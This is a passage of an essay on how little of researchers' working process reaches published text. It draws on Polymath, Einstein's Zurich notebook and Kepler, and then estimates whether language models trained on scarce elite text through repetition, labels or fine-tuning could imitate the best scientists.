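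The size of the problem also varies between fields. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, compares how often published papers present a hypothesis as successful with how often the findings replicate. For psychology, the figures are about 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The estimated gap is 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology, and all these estimates are very approximate. Chauhan suggests that the gap may be much smaller in parts of mathematics, which seems right, since a published proof is usually correct. But even a correct proof can leave out the approaches its author tried first.

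Making more papers, data and code available would not necessarily supply the history of the work behind them. Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, argues that the open-science movement has mostly opened finished products, while the thinking that led to them remains private. He contrasts this with software. The public record of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs, contains tens of thousands of changes from nearly two decades, and developers normally attach a reason to each change. He says that no major scientific research programme has an equivalent. An AI system trained to imitate programmers can therefore learn from far more text about how the work was done than one trained to imitate physicists. Samsonau argues for this difference but doesn't try to measure it.

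### A mathematical project with its working on show

In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help prove the density Hales–Jewett theorem in the comments on his blog. The project was called Polymath. The theorem says that in many-dimensional noughts and crosses, anyone who fills a fixed fraction of the squares, however small, must have completed a line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof that used advanced methods, but Gowers wanted an elementary one. The participants found one in less than six weeks.

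The project is useful here because participants were supposed to post their thoughts as they had them, and the same work led to an ordinary research paper. According to MAA (2009), a news item from the Mathematical Association of America, Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen reported in *Nature* that more than two dozen people wrote 800 substantive comments containing 170,000 words. The paper, Polymath (2009), *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, has between 17,000 and 20,000 words, though any count is approximate because it is full of formulas. That is about 10 to 12% of the length of the discussion.

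The ratio falls further with a longer period and a less selective count of comments. *An analysis of Polymath 1* found more than 1,270 comments by 133 people over 112 days. If these were as long on average as the 800 substantive ones, the discussion was about 270,000 words long, and the paper is about 7% of that length. The project also produced a second paper, on how large a set can be without containing a line, and including it would raise the percentage.

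A ratio of lengths is only a rough guide to the reported share. The true share could be higher than 10%, because a paper can summarise a week of failed work in one sentence. It could also be lower, because much of a mathematics paper consists of definitions and careful proofs that nobody needed to spell out during the discussion.

The discussion wasn't a complete record of the thinking either. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, studied the project as a sociologist. Gowers had asked people not to post anything that they had to go away and calculate on paper, but Barany found that they treated this as a guiding principle rather than a strict rule. People also edited or removed some of their comments. The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez pointed out in Scientific American that mathematicians at a blackboard communicate through voice and body language,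 which a comment thread can't capture.

The paper also gives some idea of how much of the text describes the process. Polymath calls it a "polished account" and sends readers to the blog for the thought process. About 150 words of the introduction, a little under 1% of the paper, describe how the mathematics went. The participants began with the first difficult case, expected the general case to require new ideas, and were surprised when the argument extended easily. They also mention that the more advanced methods partly inspired one step of the proof. A generous count would include a few pages on the general strategy, which explain why proofs of this type proceed in stages, but those pages are general exposition and contain little about what the participants tried.

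### Thinking that never becomes words

Most mathematicians don't work in blog comments, as the Polymath participants did. In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that he has sometimes spent weeks proving a theorem and written up only the last day's work. If "weeks" means two to six, with five working days in each, he wrote up between 3 and 10% of the days he worked. This is one person's recollection of some of his problems, and the write-up may include ideas from earlier days. Even so, the estimate is close to the Polymath ratio, which comes from a different kind of evidence.

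Fortnow notes that machine-learning systems can train on plenty of online text and video about how to solve mathematics competition problems, but research papers contain little more than theorems and proofs, with perhaps some intuition. He imagines filling this gap by having every mathematician wear a camera that records each conversation and everything they write, especially the ideas that come to nothing. He doubts that this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads, and mathematicians can rarely explain afterwards how they arrived at a clever idea. Medawar had made a similar point about hypotheses, which he thought arose by inspiration rather than by any logical method.

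The missing work is more varied than the reported share suggests. A failed calculation on a whiteboard was already in symbols, and a photograph would have saved it. Better recording, including the tool that Liu and colleagues propose for saving research conversations between people and AI agents, could preserve work of this kind. It could not preserve a sudden feeling that one problem resembles another, which may never have been in words at all.

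Fortnow may be too pessimistic about how much can't be recorded. The Polymath participants put enough of their thinking into comments for strangers to continue it. An imitator may not need to know where an idea came from if it can see which ideas an expert considered in a given situation and what the expert did with each one. But people write a comment after they have had the idea, so if the skill of the best researchers lies mainly in what occurs to them, even a complete set of comments would show only the results of that skill.

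### Estimates for both fractions

It seems reasonable to guess that the process share is 1 to 10%. The lower figure comes from the introduction to the Polymath paper. The upper figure would fit a paper that spends one page in ten on rejected alternatives and the reasons for its choices, if we are generous and include reasons given afterwards. A proper count of a few hundred papers could easily change either figure.

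If we apply these percentages to the totals for elite researchers' own wording, an average chemistry laureate, with 0.4 to 1.3 million tokens, would leave between 4,000 and 130,000 tokens of process text in published papers, the length of anything from a long magazine article to a full-length book. All 545 science laureates together would leave 1.4 to 47 million tokens, or at most about 3 tokens per million in a training set of 15 trillion. The top 1% who publish every year would leave at least 270 million tokens, which is a lot of text to learn from even if it is thinly spread.

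Researchers probably report between 3 and 40% of their work, depending on the field. For theoretical work, Fortnow's account and the Polymath ratio suggest roughly 3 to 12%, and counting the projects that mathematicians abandon would lower that range. A planned survey experiment has fewer dead ends, and a paper can describe most of the steps. If the TESS researchers published 48% of their experiments and reported four fifths of the work behind each of those (a guess), the share would be just under 40%. These figures don't count thinking that nobody could have put into words.

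Almost no one has studied whether elite researchers differ from others in how much of their work they write down. The only direct evidence comes from Franco and colleagues, who found no sign that the link between results and publication changed with the h-index or number of publications of the most distinguished researcher on each team. However, their sample contained only about 49 null results, too few to detect a moderate difference. They also tested only whether researchers write up a finished study, not how much of their reasoning successful researchers include.

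If the best researchers choose harder problems, they probably accumulate more failures per paper, and their reported share would be lower than other researchers'. Their process share could be higher, because senior authors seem to concentrate on introductions and discussions, where a paper has room to explain why the question was worth asking. Medawar might object that this explanation may have come only after the experiment.

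## Notebooks, letters and public working by exceptional researchers

Notebooks are the best way to check an objection like that, because scientists usually write in them before they know how the work will turn out. Several celebrated researchers left thousands of pages of notes and letters. The sizes here are approximate.

| Records | Size | What they contain | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
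| Isaac Newton's manuscripts | Several million words | Mathematics and physics, and a great deal of theology and alchemy | Mostly transcribed and online |
| Gottfried Leibniz's papers | 200,000 pages | Drafts, notes and letters on almost every subject | More than 60 printed volumes, with many still to come |
| Michael Faraday's diary | More than 16,000 numbered entries | Experiments and ideas, day by day, with sketches | Transcribed and printed in the 1930s |
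| Charles Darwin's letters and notebooks | 15,000 letters, plus notebooks | Correspondence in both directions, and early notes on evolution | Transcribed and online |
| Srinivasa Ramanujan's notebooks | More than 3,000 results | Formulas, with hardly any proofs | Facsimiles, and printed editions with other people's proofs |
| Linus Pauling's research notebooks | 46 notebooks | Calculations, laboratory data and ideas | Scans of handwriting |
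| Alexander Grothendieck's papers in Montpellier | 28,000 pages | Handwritten mathematics | About 18,000 pages scanned, few transcribed |
| Albert Einstein's Zurich notebook | 58 pages on gravitation | The search for the equations of general relativity | Transcribed, with a commentary |

A language model can't learn much from a scan of handwriting until someone transcribes it. Grothendieck's handwriting is notoriously hard to read, and transcription of his 28,000 pages has barely started. At 300 tokens a page, they would come to about 8 million tokens.

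The total for the transcribed material is partly guesswork, because archives count pages and letters instead of tokens. Sixty volumes of Leibniz, with 850 pages each and 400 words a page, would contain about 20 million words, or 27 million tokens. Newton's 6 million words would add 8 million tokens. Darwin's letters would add another 6 million tokens if they average 300 words each, and Faraday's diary would add a little over 1 million tokens if it is a million words long. The other collections probably add less than a million tokens in total. The sum is a little over 40 million tokens, or about 3 per million in a training set of 15 trillion.

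These 40 million tokens come from only a few people, yet they are near the top of the range for the process text in the published papers of all 545 science laureates. But much of this text has nothing to do with research. Leibniz accounts for nearly two thirds of it, and he wrote at length about law, politics and theology. If a quarter of the text records scientific work in progress, that is about 10 million tokens. There are large editions of other scientists too, but even ten times as much text would be only about 7 tokens per million of training data.

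### Einstein's search for the equations of gravity

The Zurich notebook is tiny by comparison, but historians have studied it line by line, and physicists now know the answer that Einstein was looking for. He moved to Zurich in August 1912, and soon realised that he could treat gravity as the curvature of space and time. The metric tensor, a table with ten independent numbers for each point, describes that curvature by giving the interval between neighbouring points. Einstein needed equations that say how matter determines the metric:

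something built from the metric = a constant × the energy and momentum of matter

He already knew what belonged on the right side of the equations. He wanted a left side that would let the equations keep the same form in any system of coordinates, which physicists call general covariance. The equations also had to reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity and be compatible with the conservation of energy and momentum.

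*Einstein's Research Notes on a Generalized Theory of Relativity*, by the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, dates 58 pages of Einstein's Zurich notebook to between his move to Zurich and May 1913. The historian of science John Norton has published a guide to the notebook that lets readers follow Einstein's search for general relativity almost page by page.

The notebook begins with elementary questions. Einstein writes a simple expression, calculates whether it is invariant (the same in all coordinates), and finds that it isn't. Later he uses a physical argument about falling dust to derive an operation on the energy and momentum of matter, but isn't sure that it works in every coordinate system. He tests it by applying it to the metric instead. If the operation is sound, the result should be zero or a vector. It is zero, and he writes "Stimmt" ("correct").

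The more advanced mathematics appears suddenly. The Riemann tensor, the standard measure of curvature, is at the top of one page, beside the name of Marcel Grossmann, the mathematician friend who seems to have told Einstein about it. Einstein reduces it to a simpler object, the Ricci tensor, where a modern textbook would also start. But the Ricci tensor has four terms containing second derivatives of the metric, and only one can remain if the theory is to reproduce Newton's law. Einstein notes that the other three "should vanish". He spends pages on very long expressions and abandons one calculation as too involved.

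He then removes the three terms by restricting himself to coordinates that satisfy an extra equation, now called the harmonic condition. He writes that the result is certain. But the solution fails when he checks the conservation of energy and the case of static gravity. He wrongly believed that only one of the metric's ten numbers would vary from place to place in a weak static field, and no treatment of the Newtonian case that relied on this belief could have worked. He writes that the special case is "probably incorrect", and the harmonic condition does not appear in the notebook again.

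On the next page he instead splits the Ricci tensor and keeps a part that behaves well under a smaller, but still large, class of coordinate changes. As *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019) explains, historians call this part the November tensor because setting it equal to the matter term gives the equations that Einstein published on 4 November 1915, about three years after he had them on paper.

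To get Newton's law out of the November tensor, Einstein again needed an extra condition. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, explain that the condition excluded rotating coordinates, which he badly wanted to allow because he hoped to treat the forces of rotation as a kind of gravity. He also couldn't prove that the equations conserved energy and momentum. He dropped the equations and tried a third way of extracting Newton's law from the Riemann tensor, which he pursued for a few pages.

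Einstein then started with Newton's law and energy conservation and built equations to fit them, whereas before he had started with an elegant mathematical object and tested it against physics. The new equations became known as the "Entwurf" equations, after the German word for "outline" in the title of his 1913 paper with Grossmann. They were sure to hold only under linear coordinate changes, which don't include a change to rotating coordinates. The derivation fills two unusually neat pages of the notebook, and Norton suspects that Einstein copied it from somewhere else once he knew the result. If so, the notebook lacks the working for the one set of equations in it that he decided to publish.

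Historians still disagree about why Einstein gave up the better equations. Janssen and Renn think he misunderstood the extra conditions. A modern physicist imposes one temporarily, to compare the theory with Newton's, and then drops it. They think Einstein made each condition a permanent part of the theory, so a single condition had to yield Newton's law, conserve energy and permit rotation. Norton thinks Einstein understood the temporary use but rejected the equations because he gave coordinate systems a physical reality that they don't have. Both sides have read the same pages, and Janssen and Renn say their explanation is compatible with either view.

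### What the papers of 1913 and 1915 leave out

The editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein say that the 1913 paper gives few clues to why Einstein and Grossmann abandoned the now-standard choices. In the collection's English translation of the paper, Einstein wrote that it "proves impossible" to find a suitable expression that holds in all coordinates if the equations contain no derivatives beyond the second. The notebook contains several candidates, along with the tests he thought they had failed.

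Einstein later withdrew part of the claim in a footnote to a paper he wrote with the physicist Adriaan Fokker. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein note that this footnote, too, gives no detailed explanation. Meanwhile, he defended the Entwurf equations. According to *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, he called their limited covariance a "black spot" on the theory, then devised an argument that no generally covariant equations could be physically acceptable. So the published record of these years includes a general argument against the kind of equations he had failed to find, and which he found in 1915.

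In November 1915, Einstein (1915) wrote in *On the General Theory of Relativity* that he had given up general covariance "with a heavy heart" three years earlier, and that he and Grossmann had then been quite close to the solution. He didn't say which equation they had considered or what had seemed wrong with it. Two weeks later he gave a reason in a letter to the mathematician David Hilbert (Einstein, 1915). He wrote that covariant equations were easy to find with the Riemann tensor, but hard to recognise as a generalisation of Newton's law. He and Grossmann had given them up because they seemed to conflict with that law.

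An imitator trained on the 1913 paper would learn that no such equations exist, and one trained on the 1915 paper would learn how to argue for them. Only the notebook shows Einstein deciding whether to distrust a nearly correct equation or a mistaken test, and making the wrong choice. Researchers working on hard problems must often face choices like this.

An AI system trained to imitate Einstein from his notebook would also learn his false assumption about static fields, because the assumption appears there repeatedly and nothing on those pages marks it as false.

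### Einstein's memory of how he did it

Asking the scientist might fill such gaps. Later in life, Einstein readily explained how he had found general relativity. He said that physics had led him astray and that he succeeded only when he trusted mathematics. Most historians had accepted a similar account of the autumn of 1915.

Janssen and Renn argue that Einstein misremembered. On their reconstruction, he kept working with the physics-based formalism behind the Entwurf equations but changed its definition of the gravitational field, replacing simple derivatives of the metric with the Christoffel symbols, each of which combines three such derivatives. This led him back to the November tensor, and he gained confidence because he recognised it from the mathematical route he had tried three years earlier. In his paper he used the mathematical argument, which was shorter and more persuasive, and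 he soon remembered only that one.

In the November paper Einstein called the old definition a "fateful prejudice", and in a letter that month he called the change the key to the solution. These remarks fit the reconstruction well, since it is hard to see why he would stress the definition if it had played no part. But most of what he said, then and later, fits the older account better. Janssen and Renn describe their own case as strong but largely circumstantial.

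If they are right, Einstein's recollections would be bad training data on how he worked. An AI trained to imitate him from them would learn to trust mathematical elegance over physical reasoning, even though his best result came mostly from physical reasoning.

The historian Frederic Holmes made the best-known comparison of this kind for an experimental scientist. He worked through the laboratory notebooks of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who discovered the citric acid cycle, and questioned Krebs about them over several years. Holmes came to think that discoveries that look like single leaps from a distance tend to break up into many smaller steps when the notebooks are read closely, although people seem to remember them as single leaps.

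### Why notebooks are hard to learn from

Scientists write notebooks for themselves. Einstein's notebook gives equations without explaining or deriving them, and *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) says that understanding his methods requires extrapolation and "educated guesses". The editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein had to work out that "point vector" and "surface vector" were his names for the two standard kinds of vector, and that he used dots and dashes to tell them apart. Their interpretation fits all but one of his examples.

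In a long calculation on the neat Entwurf pages, Einstein underlined some terms and marked others with a circle or a plus sign. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein explain that the marks show which terms to collect on which side of the final equation. A transcription without the underlining would lose part of the argument.

Einstein also started writing from both ends of the notebook, so the pages are not in chronological order. A program that read the transcription from front to back could learn a sequence of steps that Einstein never took.

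Experts can solve most of these problems of reading, but it is harder to work out why a calculation was done. The Collected Papers editors can reconstruct most of the calculations unambiguously, yet they say it isn't clear why Einstein did many of them. On one page he proves that a mass confined to a curved surface, with no other force on it, follows the shortest path. This is ordinary classical physics, but it is close to the central idea of general relativity, in which a falling body follows the analogous path through space and time. The historian Tilman Sauer was the first to see the point of the calculation. Norton says it is virtually impossible to see until somebody explains it.

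Einstein's secretary had labelled the notebook as lecture notes. Einstein died in 1955, and Norton published the first analysis of it in 1984. Since then historians have filled much of two thick volumes with transcription, commentary and essays. The commentary would be much better teaching material than the bare notebook, because it puts Einstein's reasons into words. But the historians know how his work turned out, and they disagree about some of the most important reasons. A model trained on their commentary would learn their interpretations along with Einstein's own thinking.

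Ramanujan's notebooks contain thousands of formulas with hardly any proofs, apparently because he worked on a slate and wiped it clean. Later mathematicians supplied proofs by their own methods, which don't show how he found the results. Faraday's notebooks are much more helpful. He wrote in sentences, numbered his entries and recorded experiments that showed nothing, although he often relied on a sketch of the apparatus to explain what he had done.

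### Kepler, who printed his failures

A few researchers have included their failed attempts in their published work. Johannes Kepler's *Astronomia nova* (1609), which announced that Mars moves in an ellipse, describes the wrong orbits he tried over years of work. He refined one model through about seventy rounds of calculation, but it was off by 8 minutes of arc, roughly a quarter of the width of the full moon. He rejected it because he trusted the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe more than his own theory.

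The mathematician Terence Tao, a 2006 Fields medalist, discussed Kepler with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026. Kepler's first published theory fitted the five regular solids between the spheres of the six known planets. He needed Brahe's data to confirm it, and was disappointed to find that the theory was off by about 10%. Tao says Kepler tried various fudges before he found that the orbits were ellipses, then took another ten years to find his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Kepler had only six data points for that law. Tao thinks he may have sensed that this was too few, which may be why he gave the law less prominence than the first two.

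Patel compares Kepler to a language model set to produce unusually random output, trying one relationship after another until something fits. Tao answers that the ideas would have been worth little without an equal amount of checking, and that Brahe deserves much of the credit. Tao also suspects that Kepler had many other ideas he never published because they didn't fit, so even an author as open about his failures as Kepler probably left an incomplete record of them.

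Kepler also tidied the list. William Donahue, who translated *Astronomia nova* into English, reported in 1988 that Kepler had presented one set of distances as independent evidence for the ellipse, though he seems to have calculated them from the finished theory. Other historians have argued that Kepler arranged his detours to win over sceptical astronomers by showing that every more conventional orbit failed. The book still contains far more process text than a modern paper, but an imitator that treated it as a diary would make a smaller version of the mistake Medawar warned about.

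### Researchers who work in public

Living researchers can leave records that need no transcription. Tao has run a blog since 2007, and Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, writes that Tao regularly posted updates there about his research, which sometimes led to long exchanges in the comments. If Tao has written one 2,000-word post a week (a guess), the blog contains about 2 million words, or 2.6 million tokens. That is at least twice as much text as an average chemistry laureate personally contributes to a lifetime of papers.

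Tao told Patel that he started the blog partly because he kept forgetting things. He would learn a clever trick, resolve to remember it, and find six months later that he couldn't reconstruct the argument. So he started writing down anything interesting he learned. These posts explain the thinking far more fully than a notebook does, because he has to be able to follow them after he has forgotten the argument. But they mostly describe ideas he already understands, and an idea that went nowhere is less likely to get a post.

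In October 2023 Tao began to learn Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs, and practised on a ten-page proof of his own. He expected it to take a week, but it took nearly a month. Hartnett reports that the hard parts were easy to translate but the simple parts took a surprising amount of work. In the ordinary paper Tao could assert that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but in Lean he had to find a proof of it in a library. A Lean proof is therefore a rare text in which an elite researcher has had to write down what he found obvious.

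But Lean doesn't record why anyone chose the steps. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that a good proof also gives readers a sense of which parts mattered most to the argument and which were routine, which they say the formal frameworks of mathematics generally don't capture.

Later that autumn Tao led a public project to translate into Lean a much more important proof, which he had found with Timothy Gowers and two other mathematicians. Volunteers claimed small pieces of it in an online chat group, and the messages show in detail how he divided up the work. He opened the channel on 13 November, four days after he and his collaborators had posted their finished paper, so the chat is an excellent record of how to check a proof but contains very little about how to find one. The Polymath discussions are still the better source for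 that.

According to a reader of the blog Computational Complexity, Gowers recorded himself solving a few mathematical problems to help people understand the process. Someone who talks steadily produces about 9,000 words an hour, so an hour of video can yield as many words as a research paper, nearly all of them about how the problem is being solved. Viewers see which idea he tries first and how long he persists with it. But the problems have to be solvable in one sitting, which excludes the choices that take a research mathematician months. A transcript also omits any thinking he does silently.

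AI research has produced some of the most complete logs. When Meta released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published a logbook of more than 100 pages in which its engineers described the training run as it happened. They recorded hardware failures, sudden jumps in the model's error, and their guesses about the causes. They often lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model. In about two months, they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times.

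An imitator could learn a lot about judgement under pressure from this log, because each entry describes a problem and a decision, and the result appears a few entries later. But the log records how the team kept a very large experiment running, and it begins after they had chosen which experiment to run. The companies with the strongest models don't normally publish anything similar about those models.

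## What an imitator can learn from a small body of elite text

Even a detailed log is a tiny part of a language model's training data. Meta's hundred pages of notes come to perhaps 50,000 tokens, out of trillions. A developer who adds such a record has to get the model to write like the few people behind it on request. A much harder problem is getting the model to learn, from so little text, what those people would do.

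### Picking out the elite writer

Treat the training text as a mixture. A fraction *e* of the documents comes from elite researchers, and the rest comes from everybody else. A model that has learned this mixture perfectly, and that starts from an empty prompt, will write like the elite about *e* of the time. A prompt changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

odds that the writer is elite = *e* ÷ (1 − *e*) × likelihood ratio

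The likelihood ratio is the probability of the prompt in elite text divided by its probability in other text. Suppose *e* is one in a million and the prompt is 10,000 times likelier in elite text. The odds that the text is elite are then about 1 to 100, so the model continues as an elite researcher about 1% of the time. If the prompt is 10 million times likelier in elite text, the odds are 10 to 1, and the model continues as an elite researcher 91% of the time. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an average chemistry laureate, whose own wording makes up about 0.06 tokens per million.

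| Likelihood ratio of the prompt | Chance of elite text, *e* = 1 in a million | Chance of one laureate's text, *e* = 0.06 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.0001% | 0.000006% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 50% | 6% |
| 10 million | 91% | 38% |
| 100 million | 99% | 86% |

A paragraph of the elite researcher's own prose can be enough to reach ratios this large, because each token of the prompt multiplies the ratio. If the researcher is 10% more likely than anyone else to write each token, the ratio reaches a million after 145 tokens and ten million after 169.

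Putting a famous name in a prompt helps less than one might expect. Einstein's name occurs in far more text about him than by him, including student essays and misattributed quotations. A prompt that introduces a brilliant physicist is probably also more likely to precede someone else's writing than a physicist's, since novelists write such introductions more often than physicists do. The opening page of a real paper is a better prompt than a description of the author's brilliance.

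### Knowing what the writer would do

Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model continues as the right person. This calculation assumes that the model can predict how that person would continue, which may be false when it has few examples. A model could assign 99% probability to the text being Faraday's diary and still predict poorly which experiment Faraday would try next. It would probably produce the experiment a competent chemist of the time would have chosen, described in Faraday's manner.

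An invented example shows why manner is so much easier to learn than judgment. Suppose a physicist's notebooks record 50 occasions when a test contradicted an equation she liked, and she distrusted the test on 30 of them. That is a rate of 60%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, so her real tendency could easily be 50% or 70%. The overall rate isn't much use anyway, because her choice will have depended on the circumstances. Five yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether anyone had repeated the test, make 32 combinations, with fewer than two cases for each on average. The same notebooks might contain 40,000 sentences, each an example of how she writes.

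Most of what a great physicist does in a day is what any good physicist would do, and the model can learn that from text by other physicists. Elite text only has to teach what the great physicist does differently. A small body of text might be enough if that comes down to a few general habits, such as checking the simplest case first. But if it consists of thousands of separate judgements about particular problems, no training method could learn them from a few notebooks. Most of the experiments below bear on this question, though none settles it.

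### Showing the model the same text again

The cheapest remedy is to repeat the scarce text during training. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly this stops working. They trained models on the same web text up to 16 times and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same error on text the models hadn't seen. The value of a repeated token is then:

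value = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) ÷ (total tokens read − unique tokens)

Suppose a model trains on 100 million tokens four times and does as well as it would have on 340 million fresh ones. The 300 million repeated tokens then had the same effect as 240 million fresh ones, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token. Chai and Xiong found that each token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to a half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes was lower for larger models, falling from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

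Too much repetition did harm. Among the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher error than the single pass. Replaying each block of text several times in a row was also much worse than spreading the repeats across training.

Those models trained only on the repeated text, whereas a developer would mix elite text with fresh text from other people. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English and measured the error on new German text. The best number of repetitions of the German text reached 15 to 20, because the fresh English kept the model from overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training examples that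 make it worse at predicting new text.

The largest model tested had 805 million parameters, far fewer than a leading system has today. The best number of repetitions rose with the length of training and fell with the size of the model. Leading systems are very large and trained for a very long time, so these effects work in opposite directions, and nobody can take the best number for them directly from these results.

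Even if 20 repetitions is right, the science laureates' own wording would make up at most 0.06% of the training text. To raise it to 1%, a developer would have to repeat it at least 300 times. In the mixture calculation, a factor of 20 makes very little difference, since about 30 more tokens of a good prompt would have the same effect. Repetition helps mainly because the model learns the elite text better.

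Even that benefit may be smaller for research than the measurements suggest. Both studies score a model by its average error over all the tokens in a text, and hardly any of those tokens depend on a difficult choice. A fifth reading of Einstein's notebook could still improve a model's predictions of his notation, but it would not add another case in which he had to choose between an equation and a test.

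### Labelling text by quality

Another remedy is to put a label at the top of each training document, such as "written by a leading researcher", and begin the prompt with the same label. In the mixture calculation, a label used only on elite text would have a very large likelihood ratio.

Elite text is hard to label automatically because it is so rare. Suppose one document in a million is elite, and a classifier correctly labels all of these but also mislabels one ordinary document in 10,000 as elite. Only about 1% of the text labelled elite would then be elite, and a model trained with that label would mostly learn to imitate the mislabelled documents. A developer could avoid this by working from a list of names, but the list would contain only people whom somebody had already recognised.

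The developer also has to decide how strict the label should be. Sedova and colleagues scored web documents with a quality classifier and treated the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the scarce text. The top 1% came to 26 million tokens and the top 20% to 982 million. The top 5% gave the lowest error early in training, but the top 10% did better after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion, the error was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which the model had by then seen far too many times.

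Applied to researchers, this would favour widening the label from Nobel laureates to the 1% of scientists who publish every year, who have written roughly a hundred times as much. But while a slightly worse web page is still a good example of a web page, it is unclear whether a very good scientist's work is a good example of what the best would do. A model trained with the wider label would learn to write like the wider group.

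Labels also can't create examples. Even if the model learns exactly which documents came from elite researchers, it still has only the 50 occasions in the physicist's notebooks to learn from.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Fine-tuning avoids the problem of rarity. After the model has trained on everyone's text, it trains on elite text alone, so *e* is 1 in this last stage.

The most impressive results come from literature. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and writers trained on leading American creative-writing courses wrote passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. Readers then compared one human and one AI passage, without knowing the source of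 either, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. The readers were 28 experts, also from the writing courses, and 516 college-educated general readers.

When the models had only instructions and a few sample passages, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio in favour of the machine was 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and the preference reversed, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. The change was smaller than these ratios suggest, since 8.16 corresponds to choosing the machine's passage 74% of the time, and 1.87 to 58%.

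Chakrabarty and colleagues found practically no correlation between the size of an author's collected works and how much fine-tuning helped. They spent $25 to $276 per author, including $3 for generating text, and training cost $25 per million tokens. That implies about 0.9 to 11 million training tokens per author, and less distinct text if the model made several passes. The headline of The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books* suggests that even less text is enough. The amount of text in an average chemistry laureate's own wording is near the bottom of the token range, and Terence Tao's blog is probably well inside it, so many elite researchers have left enough text for this kind of imitation.

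But the experiment measured style and the quality of short passages. Every writer, human or machine, received a detailed description of what the passage should contain, so nobody had to decide what was worth writing about, which is the part of the job most like choosing a research problem. The comparison was also with other people's imitations of Han Kang, not with her own writing. Part of the improvement came from removing faults unrelated to the author being imitated. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the original models' passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute some of this to fewer clichés.

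### A model of a living philosopher

An earlier experiment came closer to testing thought. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and took four answers from the model for each question without picking the best ones. Then 425 people tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

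Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the 25 experts on Dennett's work to identify his answers about 80% of the time, but the experts did so only 51% of the time. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants were near chance.

This measures whether an answer sounds like Dennett and fits what he believed. It tests more than style, because an expert would reject a well-written answer that contradicted his views. But Dennett had spent fifty years explaining his positions in print, so the model could often restate one. The experts were also asked to recognise him, so a dull answer in his voice could pass as easily as an original one. To test judgement, somebody would have to ask Dennett a question he had never published on, and see whether the model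 reached the same conclusion for similar reasons without seeing his written answer. One philosopher could answer only a limited number of these questions.

### Games, where every move is on record

Ability is easiest to measure in games. In 2019 DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units at once. AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games between highly rated players, according to Vice. The model learned to predict each of a player's actions from everything that player had seen and done before it.

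The team then fine-tuned the model on about 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, less than 2% of the original number of games. This raised its win rate against the strongest ordinary computer opponent from 87% to 96% in one type of match. That opponent wasn't very good, though. DeepMind (2019) put it at around the level of a "gold" player, and gold is the third lowest of seven leagues.

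*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of ranked human players. That is respectable, but about 2,500 points below the weakest player in the fine-tuning set. AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% only after a long period of reinforcement learning.

Expert play should be easier to imitate than research. Each recorded game contains thousands of actions, so 16,000 games contain tens of millions of decisions by excellent players. The recordings show what the player could see at the time, who won, and every action that failed, including the kind of mistake a researcher might leave out of a paper to keep it tidy. A system imitating researchers would have to learn from records like Einstein's 58 pages, which contain perhaps a few dozen important decisions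 and no final score to judge them by.

One likely reason so much elite data produced only a good amateur is that errors add up. If a model copies each action correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that it gets through 2,000 actions without a mistake is about 14%. After a mistake, it may be in a position the experts never got into, so their games contain no example of how to get out. Another reason is that the recordings leave out the players' thoughts. They show a player sending a scout to the edge of the map, but the model has to infer what she was worried about.

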